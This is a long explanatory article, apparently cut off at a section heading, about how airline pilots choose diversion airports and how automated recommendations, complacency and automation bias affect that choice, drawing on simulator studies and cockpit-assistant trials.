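# How pilots use AI recommendations and contextual information in emergencies, and the risk of automation complacency

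## What a pilot decides in an emergency, and how relying on a machine can go wrong

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination because of a failure, an illness on board, bad weather or a closure. The crew chooses the airport, often within minutes, while dealing with whatever caused the diversion. Pilots have long worked from charts, weather printouts and the radio. Software on a cockpit tablet can now collect the same information for every airport within reach and recommend the one it ranks highest. Researchers disagree about whether it should make a recommendation. Doing so saves time, but a pilot who starts from a recommendation may check it less carefully for problems.

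In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) used American incident reports to build a simulator scenario, which they discussed with four airline pilots. A twin-engine Airbus A320 is climbing out of Geneva for London Heathrow when one engine fails and does not restart. The aeroplane can keep flying, so the crew has some time, but it climbs poorly on one engine and Geneva has mountains around it. The airline would probably like the aeroplane back in Geneva, but a fairly strong wind is blowing across the runway there, which is harder to handle when all the thrust comes from one side. Paris Charles de Gaulle is much further away, though it is a major hub with excellent facilities.

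Many factors can matter in such a choice. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, interviewed eight pilots, who mentioned wind and visibility, distance, fuel, the number and size of runways, free parking spots, passenger handling, the political situation on the ground and the overland connection to the original destination. The distance to a hospital matters in a heart attack but not in an engine failure, and a crew can face both on the same flight. Some of the questions are very specific. One pilot imagined landing gear that would not come down, and asked whether the local fire brigade could lay a carpet of foam and evacuate 180 people from a burning aeroplane.

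Regulations limit the pilot's choice of airport but leave room for judgment. The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Engine inoperative* (2013), requires the pilot of a twin-engine airliner with a failed engine to land at the nearest suitable airport, measured by flying time. *AC 120-42B* (2008), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on flights far from any airport, adds that spare fuel, passenger comfort and repair facilities do not justify flying past that airport. The airline's preferences are therefore a low priority. But whether an airport is suitable depends on terrain, wind, runway condition, landing aids, fire services and even how well the captain knows it. The American rule is only an illustration here, because European rules govern a European airline's flight out of Geneva. Under the American rule, a crew that went to Paris would have to believe that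 Geneva was unsuitable, and two competent captains could disagree about that.

### FOR-DEC, and the plan made beforehand

People under stress tend to settle on a goal early and stick to it. On 12 July 2000, the landing gear of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover, would not retract after take-off. The crew flew on with the wheels out, which drastically increased fuel consumption, and planned to land at Vienna instead. Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016) recount in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* that the copilot then calculated that they had less fuel than they had first expected. The crew still continued towards Vienna, although there were airports on the way, and the engines stopped. The captain glided the aeroplane to a landing 600 metres short of the runway, and a few people suffered minor injuries. Zagreb had been close by, but Zhang and colleagues note that Vienna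 was probably better for the airline's business.

By then, Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center had devised a memory aid to counter this kind of drift. A working group set up in 1992 agreed on FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Hörmann (1994), in *FOR-DEC*, presented it as a prescriptive model, one that describes how crews should decide rather than how they usually do.

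Over Geneva, the crew would go through the steps roughly like this. For the facts, they establish which engine has failed, whether it is secure, how much the aeroplane weighs, how much fuel it has and how high the surrounding ground is. Their options are Geneva, Paris and any other airport with a long enough runway. For risks and benefits, they compare a short flight back towards mountains and a crosswind with a longer flight, on one engine, to a better-equipped airport. The working group included the hyphen to make the crew stop and ask whether anything essential is missing. They decide on an airport only after this pause. For execution, they settle who flies, who talks to air traffic control and who briefs the cabin. They keep checking until landing, because the wind at the chosen airport can change on the way. This last step might have prevented the crash landing of Flight 3378.

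Other airlines teach other acronyms (British Airways uses DODAR), and BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation office, thinks several of these models describe essentially the same thing. When Soll and colleagues reviewed them, nobody had established which works best. They also asked 14 German-speaking pilots about FOR-DEC. All had used it successfully, but eight thought it counterproductive when time is short or the solution is obvious. One pilot gave the example of a fire on board, when the crew should land at the nearest possible airport without working through the acronym. Pilots also reported that crews sometimes go through the steps to justify a decision they have already made, and a machine's recommendation could easily encourage this.

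Since FOR-DEC takes time, it helps to have done part of the first step before anything breaks. Pilots call this keeping up situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot leaving Geneva perceives a report of 16 knots of wind across the runway, comprehends that this is unremarkable with two engines and possibly critical with one, and projects that the wind will have picked up by the time the aeroplane gets back.

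The pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed described much of their work as preparation. They take extra fuel if they expect bad weather, and they always have a plan B, which they keep checking against conditions during the flight. "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs," one of them said. They plan early so that they have more time for the decision and can make it faster. Another pilot was flying to Hamburg when the airport there became unavailable. The usual alternative was Hanover. No instrument showed a problem with going there, but the pilot reasoned that half of Hamburg's traffic might do the same, which could leave the aeroplane circling on minimum fuel with no other option. The pilot therefore landed at an airport on the way.

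### How reliance on software goes wrong

Software can do part of this work for the crew, and researchers use several overlapping terms for the problems that may result. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. After the engine failure, for example, the captain might see Paris at the top of a list on the tablet and turn towards it without reading any weather reports. Paris may well be the right choice, but this is still automation bias because the captain followed the list without weighing other information.

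Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. For example, a pilot might stop comparing the computer's fuel forecast with the gauges because it has been right on several hundred flights. If the landing gear then stays down on a flight but the forecast is still calculated for raised gear, it will underestimate how much fuel the plane burns. The definition is hard to apply because it is sensible to check a very reliable system only occasionally, so anyone who calls a pilot complacent needs to know how much checking would have been right.

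A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an airport's landing aid is out of service, but the tablet has no column for landing aids and every cell in the airport's row looks fine, so the crew doesn't find out until the approach. A pilot makes a commission error by acting on a wrong automated alert or recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. For example, the tablet marks Geneva's wind in red based on an hour-old report, and the crew flies away from Geneva even though the tower has just radioed a much lighter wind.

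Overreliance means following the system when the pilot would have done better not to. For example, a crew bound for Hamburg might accept a recommendation to divert to Hanover and then run low on fuel in the queue to land. Underreliance means ignoring the system when the pilot would have done better to follow it, as when a captain who once got a poor suggestion from the tablet ignores its correct warning that a wet runway is too short and lands there. Identifying either one requires knowing what would have happened if the pilot had chosen differently, which is easy to find out in a simulator but often impossible after a real flight.

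Several of these examples depend on system limits, the boundary of what the software takes into account. The pilot has to account for anything outside that boundary. The limits need not be a defect, since no designer can list every fact that might matter, but a pilot who has forgotten what they are will take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor automatic systems and automation bias in people who use decision aids. Their model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave things to the machine. This readiness grows with the system's reliability and consistency, and depends on the person's attitudes and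 character. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks need attention. A pilot who is flying on one engine, talking to controllers and running a checklist has good reason to pay less attention to a system that has always worked.

A pilot may miss a check without deciding to skip it. They may not look at the raw data, or may look without taking them in, as people do when their minds are elsewhere. This leaves the pilot with an incomplete picture of the situation, which does no harm as long as the software is right. In the model, this creates a feedback loop in which each uneventful flight reinforces the belief that checking is unnecessary and makes the pilot more willing to leave things to the machine. An error appears only when the software is wrong or silent. It is an omission if the pilot waited for an alert that never came, and a commission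 if the pilot acted on a bad one. A failure that the pilot notices has the opposite effect on the loop and lowers trust.

The model explains why good automation can be riskier to supervise than mediocre automation, and why experience alone may not help, since pilots mostly see the system working. It is less able to explain why a pilot would read and understand the contradicting evidence but still give the machine more weight. That seems to be a problem of judgement more than attention, so a display that highlights the evidence would not fix it.

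### Three displays for the same engine failure

Designers can choose when in the decision the software helps, and Zhang and colleagues built versions of one tablet program that differ in this way. Every version has a map, a table of surrounding airports with runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel, and a box with the raw reports.

In a recommendation-only design, the system names the best option or a short ranked list when an emergency occurs, and may mark which criteria each option meets. On the flight out of Geneva, the crew would not use the tablet during the normal climb. When the engine fails, a pilot selects the type of emergency, and the tablet shows a table of airports ranked from best to worst, with up to three marked as recommendations. The researchers intended Charles de Gaulle to be one of them, as a choice pilots would accept. Cells are yellow where an airport barely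 meets a criterion and red where it misses one, and the pilot can edit the criteria.

A contextual-information design gathers and highlights facts, limits and constraints but does not name a best option. Here the table is on the screen from the start, with colour marking anything that would cause problems for any diversion, such as a wet runway. The colours change once the pilot enters the engine failure. A 16-knot crosswind that was not coloured before may now be, with a black border to show that the warning is new. The airports stay in order of flying time unless the pilot sorts them differently. Geneva would therefore be listed above Paris with its wind highlighted, and the crew would have to decide whether the wind matters more than the shorter flight. Advocates of this design want pilots to reason forward from the facts rather than backward from an answer, as a recommendation encourages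 them to do.

The combined design gives both contextual information and a recommendation. The crew sees the coloured warnings during the climb and gets the ranked list after it enters the emergency into the program. The versions therefore differ in whether the software names an airport and in whether the crew was already using it before the failure, and either could explain a difference in results.

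### Scoring a choice between acceptable airports

To compare the designs, researchers need to measure decision quality, meaning how good a choice is given what the crew could have known. The outcome is a poor measure because a careless choice can still end in a smooth landing. Most diversions also have no inherent right or wrong, as Zhang and colleagues put it. Three measures of decision quality are common.

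One is a computed optimum. The program in the Geneva case ranks airports with a function of a common kind, which could equally serve to grade pilots. Each airport $a$ gets a score

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a),$$

where $s_i(a)$ measures how well the airport does on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Missing a requirement costs more than exceeding it earns. The researchers tuned the function by hand, and there is the difficulty. Take invented numbers: Geneva gets 1 for flying time and −0.5 for wind, Paris 0.2 and 0.5. Geneva then wins if the weight on time is more than 1.25 times the weight on wind, and Paris wins if it is less. Nothing in the arithmetic says which weights are correct. If the same function also produces the recommendation, a pilot earns full marks simply by obeying.

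Using expert judgement avoids the formula but brings in the experts' habits. In a second case, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich. The researchers expected Casablanca to be the obvious choice because it was closest. Their panel of four pilots, all from the same airline, preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, whichever was quicker. They wanted to stay in Europe, where it would be easier to continue the flight and where they assumed the medical care would be better. If they were wrong about the care, grading other pilots against this panel would count a shared mistake as correct.

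The remaining way to judge a decision is to check whether the pilot considered a particular factor. The researchers turned the Hamburg pilot's story into a scenario in which the program recommends Hanover without accounting for the other aircraft heading there. A grader can check whether the pilot thought of the traffic and does not need to decide whether Berlin, Leipzig or Dresden was best. The choice of airport alone does not show whether the pilot thought of it, because a pilot who did may ask air traffic control, hear that Hanover has room, and reasonably go there. The grader depends on what pilots say aloud, and people under pressure do not voice every thought. The test also covers only one gap, which the researchers planted, so it is useful for studying what pilots do when the software leaves something out but is a poor guide to how often that happens in service.

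## What simulator experiments show about automation bias and complacency in pilots

Since around 1990, researchers have put faults into simulated cockpits to see whether pilots notice, and the Hamburg scenario, with its planted gap, continues that work. Some of the first studies came from NASA's Ames Research Center in California and dealt with checklists, the lists of steps a crew works through so that it forgets nothing. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two screen versions with the usual paper card. One required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, while the other sensed the state of the aeroplane and marked finished items automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew the simulator.

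Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how crews handled an engine shutdown, apparently on those same flights. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the crews that used it, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist. Mosier and colleagues thought the automated checklist discouraged crews from gathering information, because they could read the aeroplane's condition off it and had less reason to look at the instruments. They suspected the same of crews who performed the steps from memory, so any procedure that has become automatic may cause the problem, even without a computer.

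The percentages are less certain than they sound because so few crews took part. If the twelve crews were divided evenly among the three checklists, 75% is three crews out of four and 25% is one out of four. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

### The engine that was not on fire

Kathleen Mosier went on to study commission errors with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two other colleagues. Their best-known experiment, published in 1998, tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aeroplanes, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. Each pilot flew a simplified simulator alone.

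According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the screen that lists warnings. During the flight, that screen displayed a false warning of an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, however, they answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down.

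When they explained their decision, pilots "remembered" several other indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and reports that it recurred in a later study with two-pilot crews.

Phantom memory makes the error hard to classify. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They liken the weak kind to negligence and the strong kind to undue deference. A pilot who sincerely remembers a confirming indicator that wasn't there did not knowingly overrule the evidence. The pilot may never have looked, may have glanced at the panel and seen the fire readings they expected, or may have filled in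 the memory later when asked for reasons. A questionnaire after the flight can't separate these possibilities, which matters because they call for different displays. Putting the engine readings next to the warning would help a pilot who never looked, but it might do little for one who looks and misreads them as signs of a fire.

Mosier thinks that experience can make this worse, because experts expect the indications to fit together and tend to see a fit that isn't there. In the 1998 experiment, as Jovchevski and colleagues note, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Mosier's example from real flying is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had left the autopilot in a mode in which the same digits mean a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings look very similar on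 the panel.

How badly the pilots in the simulator behaved is debatable. There is some justification for obeying a fire warning promptly, because a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aeroplane, while one who shuts down a healthy engine loses some thrust. But the pilots had not met the standard of evidence they themselves set in the questionnaire, which counts against them. Promptly accepting a recommended airport is harder to justify, since the crew can usually take a few minutes to review it.

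Time pressure does seem to affect how well pilots diagnose problems. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots had to make diagnoses from indicators that sometimes disagreed. When the indicators disagreed, the pilots sensibly took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less often right.

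### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss events without automation, so to attribute an omission to an automated aid, a researcher has to know how often people would have missed the same event without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published that comparison in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

The participants were 80 undergraduates taking part for course credit, so the results are not about professional pilots. Each student sat alone at a screen divided into four. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, the task that needed the most constant attention. In another, a square representing the aeroplane crossed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a waypoint. The third held gauges, and the student pressed another button when one occasionally moved into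 a red zone. For half the students, the last quarter held an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

The eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

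| Type of event | Students with the aid (average) | Students without it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events with no prompt from the aid | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 events with a false prompt from the aid | 3.92 false prompts followed (65%) | No prompts to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

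These percentages often get mixed up. The students in the 1999 study had an omission error rate of 41% and a commission error rate of 65%. The pilots who shut down the engine were in the 1998 experiment. Skitka also once gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the six unprompted events, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy.

The unaided students scored almost perfectly on those six events partly because any button press counted as noticing the event, while the 88 ordinary events required the correct button. But Skitka scored both groups the same way, so the comparison between them is still valid.

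With the aid, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events, when the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve faulty ones, so the aided students did slightly better overall. But this total counts every event equally. If a mistake on a faulty event does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. In an aeroplane, shutting down a healthy engine is far more than 1.8 times as harmful as a late position report. The aid also did not free up attention for other work. The students who had it were no better at tracking the target, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult.

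These students followed most of the aid's false directions even though, on average, they underestimated how reliable it was. They estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid took responsibility off them, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, Skitka asked them about this only at the end. Somebody who has spent an hour following the aid's directions may well conclude that it was in charge, so the feeling could be a result of the behaviour rather than its cause.

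Skitka's explanation, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, depends on how hard it is to find the contradicting information. In an earlier experiment, all the information was easy to find, and the belief that computers have better judgement strongly predicted whether people followed a wrong recommendation. In tasks like this one, where a person has to keep looking for the evidence, such beliefs mattered less than attention and effort. A diversion can involve both situations, since the wind at an airport may be on the tablet in front of the crew, but someone has to make a call to find out that the hospital is closed.

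### Steady automation and missed failures

Skitka's students dealt with single messages. Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington studied what happens when people share a task over a longer period with a machine that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a desktop computer simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aeroplane's systems.

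*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what was evidently the first of the two experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from the middle. Usually the routine detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. For some participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or nine of the 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All the participants knew that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

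Participants with the alternating routine soon detected more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant routine detected far fewer. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in each of the eleven ten-minute blocks that followed. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-routine group then improved but never caught up with the other group, although the two had done equally well in practice without automation.

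Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and the attitude hardens if the device is the same every time after that. People never form a settled opinion of a routine that does well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten.

This finding is about consistency, but writers often cite it as evidence that people check a more reliable system less. For example, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency in this work as greatest when reliability was both high and constant. In the 1992 report, participants whose routine always caught 14 faults did not differ significantly from those whose routine always caught nine, though the subgroups were so small that the experiment could easily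 have missed a real difference. Merritt and colleagues also mention another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, so the claim is probably right, even though the 1992 result is the wrong evidence for it.

One reason to expect this is that a glance at the gauges often turns up a fault when the routine misses seven in ten minutes, but usually turns up nothing when it misses two. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, these fruitless glances drive the feedback loop.

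In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks. Participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Participants in the first experiment could therefore have seen the failures, but their attention was elsewhere. Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review of medical research that found it in single tasks such as reading scans for cancer.

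### When it is reasonable not to check

If attention is scarce, the people who neglected the gauges may have been using theirs well. Suppose that $p$ is the chance that the machine is wrong at a given moment, $L$ is the loss that a check would prevent in that case, and $c$ is what the person gives up elsewhere by checking. A check is worth making when

$$pL > c.$$

As a system becomes more reliable, $p$ falls, and fewer checks are worth making. A person who checks at the right rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Merritt and colleagues explain that some researchers infer complacency only from errors, which is nearly circular if complacency is also supposed to explain those errors. Others want to compare how often people check with how often they should. Parasuraman himself, in his 2010 review with Manzey, accepted that it may be rational to shift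 attention from a reliable aid to manual tasks.

The instructions in the 1992 experiment strengthen the objection. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, and only then added that they had to supervise the automation. Missing a gauge malfunction also harmed nobody, so $L$ was close to zero in the laboratory.

But both groups had the same instructions and the same harmless gauges. The participants with the alternating routine caught far more failures and were not significantly worse at the manual tasks, so the others got no measurable benefit from neglecting the gauges. Participants whose routine missed seven of sixteen faults throughout also did no better than those with the more reliable one, though it is hard to see why anyone should trust a routine that misses so many. The groups were small, so the extra monitoring may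 have hurt manual performance without the researchers detecting it. Still, the comparison suggests that the participants with the constant routines checked the gauges too little, and it does not require anyone to calculate the ideal rate of checking.

These experiments do not establish that airline pilots check too little, because airline automation fails far less often than the automation tested. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and Parasuraman's routine failed even more often. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test this. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen, and moving it to the centre did not solve the problem.

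The objection is strongest for hours of watching instruments, because the effort of checking adds up. It is weaker for a single large decision. Before shutting down an engine, a pilot needs to check only once, the stakes are high, and the other indicators are quick to read. A diversion falls in between. The stakes can be just as high, but checking a recommended airport may mean reading weather reports, comparing runways and calling someone on the radio while an engine is out. Some pilots who skip those checks will be using their time reasonably. If software made checking quicker, fewer pilots would have a good reason to skip it.

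### Measuring who is prone to complacency

People differed considerably in how they responded to the same aid. Only one of Skitka's students resisted all six false directions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. In the 1998 experiment, pilots who felt personally accountable for their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Psychologists have tried to use questionnaires to predict which pilots are likely to stop checking.

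The most widely used complacency questionnaire dates from the early 1990s. It asks people, for example, how far they agree that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues criticise it for focusing on trust in devices, some of them obsolete, when researchers now understand complacency more as a matter of attention. A pilot can distrust a system and still be too busy to watch it. The questionnaire's division into four traits was also based on only 139 people, and few researchers have tried to replicate it.

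The researchers wrote ten new statements, mostly about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and analysed the answers of 475 people recruited online. The statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it. The researchers also asked respondents how often they would check the automation in hypothetical situations. People who viewed monitoring less favourably said they would check less often, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Neither the old questionnaire nor the workload statements were significantly related to these answers.

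The monitoring statements are therefore the better instrument so far, but airlines should not use them to select pilots. The respondents were not pilots, and nobody observed how they used a machine. People's written answers about checking can be a poor guide to what they do. The pilots in the 1998 experiment shut down a healthy engine, then gave a sound answer about how much evidence an engine fire requires.

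## The case for recommending an airport

The value of automated advice depends on how well people do without it. Skitka's students did worse on ordinary events without the aid, and pilots who choose an airport unaided also make mistakes. The case for recommending an airport is that these mistakes are common and serious, and that a ranked list prevents more of them than it causes.

The first argument for recommending an airport is that choosing one takes time. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a system from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Earlier simulator work there had found that crews can take up to 20 minutes to choose an airport. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers about 280 kilometres in that time. An airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be, and a better one may have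 come within reach without the crew considering it.

Crews spend much of this time collecting information. They get the weather from air traffic control, the briefing papers or the aeroplane's radar. They check the aeroplane's condition on another screen and ask the airline about passenger handling by satellite phone. Few pilots get much practice at combining this information, since only 0.2% to 0.3% of flights in American and European airspace divert.

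Stress makes it harder to compare airports. *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which people under stress fixate on one solution, seek less information and make errors because they hurry. *Hawkeye*, DLR's description of its current project, says crews often choose nearby or familiar airports when better ones may exist, but gives no figures for how often. Niermann and colleagues found that pilots particularly favour airports within about 30 degrees of the direction they are flying, even though the best one may be behind them.

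A ranked list could correct for all of this. It includes airports the crew would not have thought of, applies the same criteria to each, and shows a busy pilot where to look first. A pilot who reads only the top three rows still compares three airports. On Flight 3378, a list that allowed for the extra fuel burned with the landing gear down might have drawn the crew's attention to Zagreb.

Supporters can also argue that gathering the facts on one screen is not enough, because the crew still has to weigh them against each other. Ten airports with 15 facts each make 150 entries. Pilots can rule out most of the airports at a glance, but choosing between the last two or three is hard, and a display without a ranking leaves that choice to the crew.

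### How the software ranks airports

The weighted sum that Zhang and colleagues use to rank airports penalises a shortfall more than it rewards a surplus. A simple subscore of this kind is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} d_i & \text{if } d_i \ge 0 \\ 3d_i & \text{if } d_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $d_i$ is how far the airport is above or below the requirement for criterion $i$, measured in some convenient unit. The factor of three is invented, as are the airports and all the numbers in this table. The subscores are in brackets.

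| Criterion | Requirement | Unit | Airport A | Airport B | Airport C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway left after stopping | At least 500 m | 500 m | 750 m (+0.5) | 750 m (+0.5) | 1,500 m (+2) |
| Crosswind | At most 15 knots | 5 knots | 17 knots (−1.2) | 10 knots (+1) | 5 knots (+2) |
| Fuel on arrival | At least 2 tonnes | 1 tonne | 4 tonnes (+2) | 3.5 tonnes (+1.5) | 2.75 tonnes (+0.75) |
| Flying time | At most 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes (+2) | 20 minutes (+1) | 35 minutes (−1.5) |
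| **Score if every weight is 1** | | | **3.3** | **4.0** | **3.25** |
| **Score if the weight on time is 2** | | | **5.3** | **5.0** | **1.75** |

With equal weights, the program recommends B, the only airport that meets every requirement. The recommendation depends on the extra penalty for shortfalls. Without it, the scores would be 4.1 for A, 4.0 for B and 4.25 for C, and B would come last.

Doubling the weight on time puts A first. That may be right if a passenger is having a heart attack, but A's crosswind is still two knots over the limit, and its short flying time outweighs this in the total score. Being close also raises A's score twice, because a shorter flight leaves more fuel in the tanks. A pilot who sees only the ranking cannot tell any of this.

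Designers can prevent the first problem by removing unsafe airports before ranking the others. DLR's EIAAA suggests only airports where the aeroplane can land within the limits set by its manufacturer, the regulator and the airline. If no airport qualifies, it lists those with the lowest risk and warns the crew that landing there would exceed the limits.

Choosing the weights takes judgement, but so does a pilot's own choice of airport. A captain who turns back to Geneva in a crosswind has also weighed time against wind, probably without putting numbers on either. Designers can set the weights months in advance, with expert advice and without the pressure of an emergency. But they have to set them without knowing the particular flight, and the resulting recommendations can be hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their program, although it involves no machine learning,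 has so many criteria that users would struggle to work out why it recommends a given airport.

### NASA's planner and the pilots on the ground

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways by expected loss of life, counting passengers, crew and people on the ground. It combines the risks of the route, the approach, the runway and the airport's emergency services. NASA first designed it for damaged airliners. The cockpit screen in that version was so small that the planner explained its rankings in two-letter codes, such as "CE" when the clouds were almost too low for the approach.

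Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, tried a version with a larger display as part of NASA's research into whether one pilot could fly an airliner with help from the ground. Thirty-five airline pilots acted as the ground operators. When something went wrong on a simulated flight, such as a fire in a wheel well, the operator pressed a button to get a ranked list and discussed it with the pilot in the aeroplane, who was working with the researchers. The operators then filled in a questionnaire, which produced 210 responses per question in total.

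After 60% of trials, operators agreed that the planner had made the emergency easier to handle. In 73%, they said they understood why it had chosen its top recommendation. In 43%, they thought they could have chosen an airport just as easily without it, but they left that question blank in another 39%, so their opinion of the planner's value is uncertain.

Several operators wanted better explanations, and one complained that the planner did not show why it had not recommended the closest airport. This matters in practice because of the American rule on engine failures. Dao and colleagues planned a version that would let operators set the weights themselves, and NASA later ran an experiment on explanations.

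In more than 80% of trials, operators viewed at least one other airport or runway before accepting the top one. Dao and colleagues suggest that this could be a sign of well-judged trust. But the script required operators to accept the top recommendation even if they found something wrong with it, so the study cannot show whether pilots would reject bad advice. Crews made no later changes to the recommended route in 74% of trials, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of the planner's quality.

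### When pilots pass over the first airport

At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Watts and colleagues let pilots choose freely where to land. Their aid showed routes to possible landing sites on the navigation display and listed the sites by score, with subscores between zero and one for each. The scores came from one commercial pilot with more than 20,000 flying hours, who had studied every scenario without a time limit. The researchers entered them by hand, so the program did not calculate any scores during the experiment.

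Eight airline pilots then acted as first officer in eight emergencies each, including engine failures, a fire and jammed controls. They took 110 seconds on average to choose a site, and in 37 of the 64 cases they chose the one the expert had ranked first.

The researchers graded the pilots against the same ranking that the aid displayed, so a pilot who always chose its first site would have got a perfect score. The pilots passed over that site 27 times, which suggests they were not following the aid blindly. By the study's standard, all 27 choices were mistakes, which would make relying on the aid too little the main problem. But that standard depends on one expert's opinion. In the fire scenario, seven of the eight pilots disagreed with the expert, even though the researchers had designed the scenarios to have one clearly best answer. One pilot said afterwards that in a fire the only thing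 that matters is the nearest runway.

Watts and colleagues mainly studied a dial that hid unsuitable types of landing site. With the dial, pilots chose one of the expert's top two sites in 84% of cases, compared with 66% without it, and took about 11 seconds longer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but every pilot said the dial improved the aid. Pilots had the aid for every choice, so the experiment does not show whether the ranking itself improved their decisions.

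Pilots in a French simulator also chose airports other than the one ranked first. Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022), in *HARVIS*, tested a tablet assistant at ENAC, the national civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eight professional pilots flew from Málaga towards Munich twice, once with an engine failure and once with a sick passenger. After the engine failure, only one pilot reportedly took the assistant's first option. Others preferred a longer runway, an airport with a maintenance hangar or one they already knew. With the sick passenger, half flew on to a bigger airport, where they expected better help.

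These pilots took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical case. Bejarano and colleagues consider this quick compared with the usual process, but they had no group of pilots working without the assistant. These times aren't comparable with DLR's 20 minutes or Georgia Tech's 110 seconds, because the emergencies and the pilots' other duties were different.

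All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would use it in service. When Bejarano and colleagues asked which airport they would have chosen without it, five could not say because they would have needed more information. This supports the claim that scattered facts slow pilots down. It is weaker support for ranking the airports, since a display with no recommendation could have supplied the missing facts. However, the pilots also complained that the assistant showed too much data and too many airports, and a short ranked list would help with that.

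The pilots missed having a colleague who would question their reasoning. The assistant also didn't account for traffic around the airports, the same gap that Zhang and colleagues deliberately built into the Hamburg scenario. Bejarano and colleagues list traffic among the things to add.

### DLR's assistants

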